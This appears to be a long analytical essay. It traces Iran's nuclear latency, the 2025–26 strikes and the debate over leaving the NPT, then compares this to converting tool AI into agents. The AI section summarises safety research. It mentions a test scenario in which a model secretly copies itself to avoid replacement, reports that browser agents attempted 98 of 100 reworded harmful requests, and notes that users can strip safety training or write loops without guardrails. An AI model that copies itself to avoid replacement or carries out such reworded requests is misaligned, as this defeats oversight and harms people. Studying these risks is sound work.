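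Opponents, above all Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, objected that the limits would expire and leave Iran with an industrial enrichment programme and international approval for it. Supporters answered that Iran would still be under inspection then and still bound by its treaty promise. The two sides disagreed about how much latency other governments should tolerate in a country they did not trust, and the NPT does not settle that question.

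### From the American withdrawal to 60 percent

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He complained that the limits were temporary and did not cover missiles. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in stages, arguing that the agreement allowed it to reduce its commitments when others did not meet theirs.

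Iran enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol the next month. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent, saying it needed the material for medical isotopes. Radio Farda, the Persian service of an American-funded broadcaster, reported in November 2025 that Western governments see no plausible civilian reason for enriching so much uranium so highly.

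Enriching uranium to 60 percent, as Iran did, takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran was probably one or two weeks from having enough material for a bomb. The NPT sets no numerical limit on enrichment. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but after February 2021 they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it stored them.

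### An asset until the spring of 2024

Iran had therefore become a threshold state by October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and a regional war began. Brewer uses the war to test whether that status protected Iran. His article, published in June 2026, draws on official statements, American intelligence assessments, press reports and private conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He treats the nuclear option as one of three parts of Iran's deterrent, along with its missiles and the armed groups it supported, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

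In the first phase, up to the spring of 2024, Iranian leaders seem to have believed that the option was working. The United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA board in November 2023 and March 2024, and urged its European allies to do the same. Western diplomats said that Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and escalating in the region. After the November meeting ended without a censure, Iran returned to a faster rate of producing uranium enriched to 60 percent.

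American forces in the region also reacted slowly to attacks by groups that Iran backed. They first struck back in October 2023, after 19 attacks in ten days, and the number of attacks had passed 170 by early February 2024. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. A predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared the programme to a car for which Iran had made the engine and the gearbox separately.

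Even then, the protection had limits. After a militia killed three American soldiers on 28 January, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made the militias there stop their attacks. After private warnings from Western governments, Iran also diluted a small amount of its 60 percent enriched uranium for the first time.

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus and killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards. Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel on 13 April. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the Guards officer responsible for defending the nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Officials had threatened before to enlarge the programme, but they had never threatened so openly to build a bomb. On 19 April Israel destroyed air-defence equipment near a nuclear site but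 did not attack the site itself. Iranian officials may have taken this as proof that the warning had worked.

### A liability afterwards

Over the rest of 2024 Iran lost much of what had protected the programme. Israel killed Hezbollah's leadership and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. On 26 October Israel responded to a second Iranian missile attack with air strikes that destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems and twelve large mixers used to make missile fuel. The Syrian government, Iran's only state ally in the region, fell in December.

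Iranian leaders mostly stopped making nuclear threats that October, when they would have had good reason to repeat them if they still thought they worked. Thirty-nine of parliament's 290 members called for a new defence doctrine, but Eslami played down leaving the NPT, pointing out that it would require legislation and then 90 days' notice. Brewer infers that Tehran had come to believe the threats made an attack more likely. The change may also have come partly from Masoud Pezeshkian, a more moderate president elected that July after his predecessor died in a helicopter crash.

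In private, Iranian scientists were moving closer to a weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies detected computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work useful for a bomb. By July, the American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. Around the end of the year, Iran reportedly began considering a cruder design that it could build faster. American officials did not take any of this to mean that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

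Iran's European critics had lost patience by June 2024, when the IAEA board censured Iran for the first time since November 2022. The United States reluctantly supported the censure.

### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance. Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations, according to the IAEA report of November 2026 published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. TRT Global, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman accused the governments that had voted for the resolution of preparing the ground for the attack. Netanyahu has said he ordered preparations in November 2024, so the vote can at most have made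 the attack easier to justify.

Being close to a bomb did not protect Iran from attack, and Iran did not carry out its threat to build one. Among the reasons Brewer gives are Iran's weak responses to earlier attacks and Israel's intelligence, which was so good that Israel expected to detect a dash for a bomb in time to stop it. Hezbollah could no longer retaliate effectively on Iran's behalf. The Biden administration had opposed strikes on nuclear sites, but Trump was willing to let Israel go ahead. Latency gave Israel a reason to attack while Iran was unusually vulnerable, and Brewer considers Iran's secret weapons research a key factor in Israel's decision.

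### How much the Iranian case proves

Brewer acknowledges that outsiders can seldom establish why an adversary held back, and that Iran's leaders did not all think alike. Some of the nuclear threats of 2024 were probably deliberate, while others came from officials arguing in public. Readers also cannot check his private conversations.

His evidence that Iran's threshold status failed to deter a major attack is very strong, since the attack happened. How much Iran's latency caused the attack is less clear. Between October 2023 and June 2025, Iran's enrichment and weapons research advanced, its conventional defences collapsed, and the United States changed presidents. Any of these could have made an attack more likely, and one country's history isn't enough to separate their effects. Israel spared the enrichment plants in October 2024, when Iran was already badly weakened, and Brewer attributes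 that more to American opposition than to fear of an Iranian bomb. If he is right, the later change in the American position mattered a great deal.

The apparent success of the first phase has the same weakness. Washington was trying to prevent a regional war for several reasons, including hopes of a new nuclear deal and of an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia, so it might have been nearly as patient with an Iran that had no centrifuges.

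Iran is a difficult case for Matthew Fuhrmann's theory of latent deterrence. It was attacked even though it could make fissile material, had a great deal at stake and, as far as American and Israeli intelligence could tell, had not decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann could answer that the last of these conditions concerns what adversaries believe. At very high latency, an Israeli minister may see little practical difference between a government that has decided to build a bomb and one that could decide next week. But if any attack can be taken as proof that the condition was not met, the theory is hard to refute. Tristan Volpe's argument that too much latency undermines a state's assurances fits Iran better.

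### The return of sanctions and the second war

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure at the end of August, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as legally invalid. The restored resolutions again required Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said enrichment had already stopped because the plants had been bombed.

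Grossi and Araghchi agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025. On 20 November the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution calling on Iran to account for its uranium and bombed plants "without delay". The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after the last round of American-Iranian talks. Brewer writes that this time they aimed to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces. The first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated against American bases and energy facilities in the Gulf and has restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the memorandum would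 have had Iran at least dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington waived sanctions without ending them permanently.

The June agreement broke down within weeks in a dispute over the strait. On 1 December a Qatari mediator was still trying to restart the negotiations after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Euronews thought that the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being, but the two sides exchanged fire in the Gulf in November. The uranium remains in dispute, and Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, has ruled out sending it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

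On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted for the resolution, four more than backed the 2025 resolution, and eight abstained. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, as they had the previous November, according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info. The referral has few practical consequences, because the old UN sanctions were already back in force and Russia and China can veto new ones.

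### The uranium that inspectors have not seen

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the figure is an estimate for that date, not a measurement of the current stock. Brewer writes that the stock survived the June 2025 strikes in tunnels too deep for American bombs. Inspectors have not been able to confirm that or learn whether Iran has moved any of it.

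A small hidden plant could finish the enrichment. If one of Iran's better centrifuges does about 5 SWU a year, as outside analysts commonly estimate, a single chain of 174 would need around five weeks to produce enough material for one bomb. Nobody has shown that Iran has such a plant running, and Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium into metal and build the weapon.

A new enrichment plant at Isfahan is one possible concern. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked before they could. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November 2026 its inspectors had still not entered it.

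Grossi told the board on 18 November that the IAEA had lost track of the enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency normally aims to detect a diversion of this kind of uranium within one month. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September 2026, but not the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing. This reflects a lack of evidence and does not show that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants.

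Iran refuses access while the threat of attack continues. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Eslami argued that the IAEA cannot demand inspections of bombed sites unless it also condemns the bombing, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA nuclear inspections*. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, and the November report describes attacks on peaceful ones as contrary to the UN Charter, but the agency's board has punished only Iran.

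Grossi says that Iran's legal duties do not lapse because of a war. At a press conference in September, also covered by Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that Iran owed a special report on how the attacks had affected its material and had not filed one. He also rejected the safety objection, since his inspectors work near the front line in Ukraine. Iran's position is weakest on the report, which it could write without letting anyone into a dangerous building. Its concern about access is more understandable, because the uranium's exact location would help anyone planning another strike. Trump said in late November that a new attack would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a deep site near Natanz. He added that the United States had seen no real activity there, according to Sky News Arabia.

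### The debate about leaving the treaty

Members of parliament filed a bill to leave the NPT in March 2026, while the war was keeping parliament from meeting, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 agreement into effect and support nuclear cooperation with friendly countries. According to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee said that the treaty had neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor prevented attacks on its facilities. He added that Iran still did not want nuclear weapons.

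After the September referral, another lawmaker submitted an urgent bill to leave the treaty and said that membership brought Iran "nothing but losses", according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Rezaei said that month that American and Israeli actions gave Iran grounds to leave, but that it had not decided whether to do so and its nuclear doctrine was unchanged (Report's *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026)). On 1 November he said it was unclear whether Iran would stay in the treaty if war broke out again, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

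On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, also took up the idea, calling for a review of Iran's membership of the treaty and a new defence doctrine. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) gives this more weight than the parliamentary bills because the assembly elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him in March. The assembly left the decision to Mojtaba. The Bulgarian site Vesti reported that on 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of the national security committee, also deferred to the leadership, saying that parliament would pass a law quickly once it decided.

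A proposal reported at the start of December would remove that step. According to ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*, the professors' branch of the Basij, a state militia, has sent parliament a draft under which Iran would leave the treaty automatically if anyone attacked its nuclear sites. Its sponsors argue that parliament may be unable to meet after an attack and that a fixed rule would deter one. The rule would make Iran's threat to leave more believable, but Article X would still require three months' notice, during which an attacker could continue bombing.

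Iran could reasonably argue that attacks on safeguarded plants are "extraordinary events" that justify withdrawal under Article X, but it is less clear what it would gain by leaving. It already keeps inspectors away from the sites that matter most, and withdrawal would end its claim under Article IV and give its enemies a new argument for attack. Threatening to leave may be more useful to Iran than leaving, much as threatening to build a bomb once seemed more useful than building one.

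### Rival lessons

Brewer concludes that hedging made Iran less safe. As Iran lost its other defences, it relied more on the nuclear option, and the closer it came to a weapon, the more reason Israel had to strike. This is probably right for a state with a powerful enemy, no protector and a programme that foreign intelligence services have penetrated. It applies much less to Japan or Germany. Even for Iran, the strategy worked for about twenty years and helped bring the sanctions relief agreed in 2015.

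Many Iranians draw the opposite conclusion, that the mistake was to stop short of a bomb. They compare their country with North Korea, which left the treaty, tested a weapon and has not been invaded. The Bulgarian newspaper Trud, relying on *Military Watch Magazine*, reported this comparison in November 2025. The comparison leaves out North Korea's border with China and the artillery it had within range of Seoul long before its first test. Trud also reported a claim by a former official, Mohammad-Javad Larijani, that Iran had adopted a doctrine of staying two weeks away from having a weapon, but he offered no evidence that Iran could still do that after the bombing.

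Iran would also have had to survive the dash to a bomb. If Israel could detect a few months of computer modelling and metallurgy, it would probably have noticed the enrichment and assembly of a weapon and attacked sooner. A finished bomb might not have stopped every attack, since Iran fired missiles at nuclear-armed Israel twice in 2024, but it might well have prevented a war aimed at overthrowing the government. The strongest evidence for those who wanted a bomb is that neither treaty membership nor restraint protected Khamenei, but that does not show that Iran had a safe way to build one. In 2026 Iran gained more bargaining power from the Strait of Hormuz than it had from its centrifuges.

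For inspectors, the main lesson is that the strikes destroyed much of the world's knowledge of the programme along with the plants. Before June 2025 the IAEA could say how much 60 percent uranium Iran had, to a tenth of a kilogram. Supporters of the strikes can reply that Iran has apparently not enriched any uranium since, that knowing the size of the stock was little comfort when it was two weeks from weapons grade, and that Iran's refusal of access has kept inspectors out as much as the bombs have. These replies have some merit, but the loss of knowledge will outlast the war. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the rest is under rubble, leaked from a broken container or went somewhere else, which may be very hard after a bombing.

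## How a tool AI becomes an agent

Iran came close to a bomb using enrichment, which the NPT permits for peaceful purposes. Proposals to permit tool AI and restrict AI agents raise a similar question about how much work it would take to turn a tool into an agent.

### Proposals to permit tools and restrict agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the distinction between tool AI and agent AI well known in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He was criticising the institute's expectation that highly capable AI would be an agent, possibly with disastrous goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky's tool calculates which action would most increase some quantity, then shows the user that action, the reasons for it and the alternatives. An agent makes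 the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky thought developers could build even very powerful AI as a tool. But if the two differ only in the last step, anyone who can add that step can turn a tool into an agent.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes prohibiting AI systems that combine high degrees of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is highly capable at only that game. Aguirre would allow systems with two of the three properties but manage them carefully. If a permitted system acts by itself, he wants its developer to state the probability of failure and justify that estimate.

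In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the tool less useful, since a doctor asking which treatment to give is asking what to do.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain its data, then answer questions with probabilities averaged over those theories. They break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to compute probabilities.

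A successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the part that answers questions, which it calls the Predictor. Its training data would record who claimed what. A flat-earth website's claim would be recorded as a fact about what the website says, and the Predictor would have to work out separately whether the claim was true. Similarly, a writer's stated goal would be evidence about the writer instead of something to imitate. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The paper sets requirements for labelling the data but does not supply a finished method.

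### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. A short program can turn it into an agent by repeating these steps:

1. Give the model a goal, a list of permitted commands and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Ask for the next command.
3. Run that command.
4. Add the command and its result to the record.
5. Return to the first step, unless the model has answered that the task is finished.

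Developers use the term "scaffolding" for the software around the model. Suppose the secretary of a chess club wants a list of members who have not paid this year's fee. The table shows three rounds of the loop.

| Round | Command from the model | Result added to the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List the files in the club's folder | There are two files, "members" and "payments" |
| 2 | Find the names in "members" that are missing from "payments" | Ahmed, Costa and Lind |
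| 3 | Save those names in a new file called "unpaid" | File saved |

On the next call, the model outputs a message that the task is finished. It needs no memory of its own, because the program gives it the whole record each time. The second command uses file names from the first result, so the model can base its commands on earlier results instead of generating them all in advance.

The secretary could have done all this by hand, typing in each command and pasting the result back. She would have been using a tool, because she decided at every step whether to go on. When the program takes over her part, the combined system is an agent, although the model has not changed.

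### Using a predictor to choose actions

A system trained only to make predictions can also supply the next command. To predict what a good bookkeeper will do next, it needs much of the knowledge the bookkeeper uses to decide. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that this already applies to a language model trained only to reproduce human text. If the input states a goal, the output is roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

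The Scientist AI Predictor returns probabilities, so a program would first need candidate commands, perhaps from an ordinary language model. It could then use the Predictor to estimate how likely an expert bookkeeper would be to choose each one. If the probabilities were 70, 20 and 10 percent, it would run the first command. It could also estimate how likely the secretary would be to have a correct list by noon if the program ran each command. An agent that chose commands by this second estimate would not be imitating anyone, so with good enough predictions it could outperform human experts. This is close to Karnofsky's tool calculation, except that the program also carries out the answer.

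The 2025 Scientist AI paper warns that a user could turn the system into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. The system would start afresh with each query, which is meant to keep a persistent agent from forming inside it. But an outside program can keep the record, as in the chess club example, and the paper says that feeding outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn the system into an agent.

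The main technical safeguard in the 2025 paper is a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm. If the estimate is too high, the system withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues say this guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, and that technical measures need support from laws and international treaties.

In the 2026 design, any agency belongs in scaffolding code that people can read and audit, and the Predictor checks what the code proposes to do. The check compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer (p₁) with the probability if it withholds the answer (p₀). It withholds the answer when

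ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

where α is a threshold chosen by the designers. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a single release could raise the odds of harm by at most about 10 percent. An agent may take hundreds of steps, however. If 100 releases each came just under the threshold and their effects added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, taking a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 percent. The paper acknowledges that acceptable steps could combine in this way, and its safety argument assumes that the total stays within a set limit. Anyone building a real system would have to show that it does.

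The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that steers people towards harm. The probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar error scores, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many errors that all served the same plan. In their example, causing serious harm through a mental-health chatbot takes 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If these were independent and each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the figure is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. But the example shows how much the argument depends on errors not having a common cause.

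The paper explicitly leaves out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. Its design might still make agents safer, because their goals would be in readable code rather than hidden inside the model. The design would do much less to enforce a ban on agents, because a user with a copy of the model could write a loop without the guardrail. Keep The Future Human notes that people generally remove safety measures once a model is openly available.

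### What conversion costs

The program itself can be very short. In 2025 researchers at Princeton and Stanford released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and lets a model act only by typing commands into a computer. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65 percent of the 500 software bugs in a test that was standard at the time. But Anthropic had already trained that model to use tools, and the 100 lines don't include the work that training took. The result shows only that a model trained this way needs little extra code to act as an agent.

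Part of that preparation can be fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 examples of agents' work on software and research tasks. The resulting model scored 73.5 percent on AgencyBench, a test of long tasks of this kind, compared with 45.1 percent for GLM-4.5, the best of the four established models the paper names. The paper also reports a relative improvement of 53.7 percent over training on 10,000 examples, which implies a score of about 48 percent for the larger set.

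There were only 78 examples, but they took a lot of work to produce. They averaged 42,400 tokens, the word fragments that models process, for a total of about 3.3 million. Sixty of the tasks came from developers and researchers at work. The team picked the other 18 from several thousand that an AI had written from real software changes, and four doctoral students judged the quality of the AI-written tasks. People then recorded the examples by working through the chosen tasks with an AI. This is still a small project by the standards of AI development. But Xiao and colleagues compared agents with other agents, so their result does not show how much it would take to turn a system that had only answered questions into an agent.

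Better scaffolding can also make an agent more capable without any change to the model, for example by giving the model a more useful record of its past actions. Such a gain is a difference between two agents, so it measures the effect of better scaffolding, not the effect of turning a tool into an agent. A rating made when a model is released may also become too low as people write better software for it.

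The agents of 2023 are evidence that turning a tool AI into an agent is harder than the short programs suggest. After OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, hobbyists ran it in loops using programs such as AutoGPT, and the resulting agents often repeated themselves or lost track of the task. *WebArena* (Zhou et al., 2023) tested agents on realistic tasks on copies of ordinary websites. The best GPT-4 agent completed about 14 percent of the tasks, and people completed 78 percent. One reason is that errors accumulate in a loop. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish a twenty-step task only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 82 percent of the time.

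Developers have since improved their models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it had used more than 1,800 simulated environments to train its model as an agent. All the model's later training together used over a tenth as much computing power as its original training. That is far more than a hobbyist could afford, but for a company that already had a strong predictor, it would cost much less than training a new one.

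How much work it takes to turn a tool AI into an agent depends on what the tool has already learned. If a company trains a model to act and then sells it only as a chatbot, a user with enough access could convert it in an afternoon. A system like the Scientist AI Predictor, with no training in how to act, might need much more work, unless its predictions were so good that a simple loop was enough. A clean test would put a highly capable model with no such training into a loop, but nearly all of today's leading models have had some. Giving the Predictor that training would also undermine the argument for its safety, which Bengio and colleagues say no longer applies once training rewards real-world results.

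### Why users would choose agents

Even if converting a tool AI into an agent takes some effort, many users will have a reason to do it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would have an economic advantage because they do not have to wait for people. If a task takes 200 actions and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval alone takes an hour and forty minutes. A company that drops the approvals finishes sooner, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same.

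Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem, while a tool learns from whatever people give it. If he is right, society would lose some scientific progress as well as convenience by restricting agents.

The economic argument has held up well. Bengio and colleagues observed that by early 2025 the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. The argument is strongest for work such as programming, where people can usually undo a mistake, and weaker where one wrong action could kill a patient. *Keep The Future Human* accepts that medical advances would take longer with tools alone, which it calls "a real cost", but argues that humanity can build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely.

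Bengio and colleagues partly answer the argument about learning. Scientist AI could calculate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty about which competing theory is right, and people could then run the most informative ones. This would keep some of the benefit of letting an AI choose its own data, though research would still go only as fast as people could run the experiments.

### Whether safety tests still apply after conversion

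A government that permitted tool AIs would probably require safety tests, and the results might not apply to agents that users built from the tested model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one example, testers tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at that company would come across the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and would have to infer what it meant. It could also act on the news, whereas the tested model only picks an answer. They call their case preliminary and say it is still an open empirical question whether the answers predict an agent's behaviour.

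In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured part of the effect by giving six leading models the same kinds of safety questions directly and through three types of scaffolding, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

| Scaffolding | How it works | Average change in safety score |
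| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | The model alternates reasoning with actions | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | Several copies of the model work on the answer | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The program splits up the question, then combines the partial answers | −7.3 points |

The two small changes fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Much of the map-reduce drop may come from how he measured safety. When the program split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options. Even without that scaffolding, changing from multiple-choice to open questions moved most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

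These tests still scored answers to questions, so they reveal little about whether an agent would carry out a harmful task. Kumar and colleagues examined that more directly in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024) and found that models that refused harmful requests in a chat often attempted them when controlling a web browser. After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 out of 100.

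Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each combination of model and scaffolding separately. A developer can do this for the agents it sells but cannot test scaffolding its customers have not yet written.

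## Nuclear latency and AI conversion compared

A plant that has made reactor fuel has already done about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Similarly, a developer who has trained a capable tool AI may have done most of the work needed for an agent. The remaining work differs between the two cases.

| | From civilian nuclear material to a bomb | From a tool AI to an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
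| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which each bomb uses up | A capable model, which any number of agents can share |
| Time | Weeks for the bomb parts at best, usually months or years for a weapon | An afternoon if the developer trained the model to act, perhaps much longer if not |
| Cost | An enrichment or reprocessing plant and a weapons workshop | About 100 lines of code, or a large further training run |
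| Visibility | Inspectors measure declared material but may miss a secret plant | A program on a private computer gives outsiders nothing to see |
| Who can do it | A few dozen governments at most | Anyone with access to the model and some programming skill |
| Copying and recall | Nobody can copy the material, and a state can ship it abroad or dilute it | Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them all |
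| Existing use | Five states had tested a weapon when the NPT opened for signature in 1968 | Companies sell agents to the public |

### Inputs, time and cost

Nuclear export controls work because nobody can make a bomb without uranium or plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, and better algorithms can partly replace them.

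That argument is about building models. Converting a finished model takes even less, just a copy of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or an account with the company that runs it. A bomb-maker would use about 655 kg of reactor fuel for each bomb, whereas thousands of agents can run on copies of the same weights. Agents need chips to run, so a shortage would limit how many operate at once but would not stop someone from making the first one.

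Nuclear inspection also relies on conversion taking time. The IAEA's shortest estimate is 7 to 10 days, for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form. Scheduled inspections could not give warning of a conversion that takes an afternoon. A model with no training in how to act might take longer to convert, which would give governments more warning.

The two cases look more alike in the share of work done early. DeepSeek's figures imply that its model's original training took up to about 91 percent of the total computing power. But this share reflects one company's choices, whereas the enrichment figure follows from physics and applies to every country. Some of DeepSeek's later training also taught skills other than taking actions.

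### Visibility, copying and existing use

A developer can see the requests customers send to a model through its service, so it could notice a program sending hundreds in a row and close the account. It can't see the requests if a customer runs a private copy of the model.

Only 31 countries had built enrichment or reprocessing plants by 2012, and the NPT puts its obligations on governments. Far more people can write a short program. A government that joined a treaty against AI agents would have to enforce it on its own companies and citizens.

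The closest nuclear precedent for copied weights is A. Q. Khan's centrifuge drawings, which other people copied and no government could fully recover. But Pakistan needed about a decade to get from those drawings to weapons-grade uranium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights already has the finished model.

The NPT asked most of its members to give up a weapon they did not have. AI agents, however, are already in commercial use, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even freely downloadable models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Banning agents would therefore be more like asking Japan to close its enrichment plant than asking Mexico not to build a bomb. Peaceful nuclear explosives were easier to give up because they failed commercially.

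### Uses and limits of the nuclear analogy

Most comparisons of AI with nuclear technology cover broader subjects than latency. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works discuss the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

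Hatz finds that these writers often use the analogy to borrow concepts such as deterrence or to draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, rather than to copy a nuclear institution. They also point out that governments once seriously discussed international ownership of nuclear plants, which makes equally ambitious ideas for AI easier to raise. The analogy can serve these purposes despite differences between the technologies. For example, it is useful to know that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

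In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that nuclear technology and AI both depend on finite physical inputs, but think the important similarities end there. One difference they give is a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. They say reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, but Japan has reprocessed used fuel for civilian reasons since the 1970s and holds plutonium that could go into a weapon. On this point nuclear technology resembles AI more than they allow. They are more convincing about copying, because developers can do very little to stop a model from spreading after they release it, and users can cheaply remove its safety training.

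AI Frontiers adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI grows gradually with performance. This is fair for finished weapons, but nuclear latency also comes in degrees, so it is a better match for AI than the bomb is. Gradual change is a practical problem for any treaty on agents, because no event comparable to a nuclear test would show that a tool had become an agent.

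### Controls on chips and weights

Supplier restraint, the approach of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, would mean refusing to export advanced chips and the weights of leading models. The United States nearly adopted such a system in 2025. President Joe Biden's "AI diffusion rule" covered both chips and weights and sorted every country into one of three groups, with almost no restrictions for a few close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). President Trump's administration planned to repeal the rule before it took effect that May.

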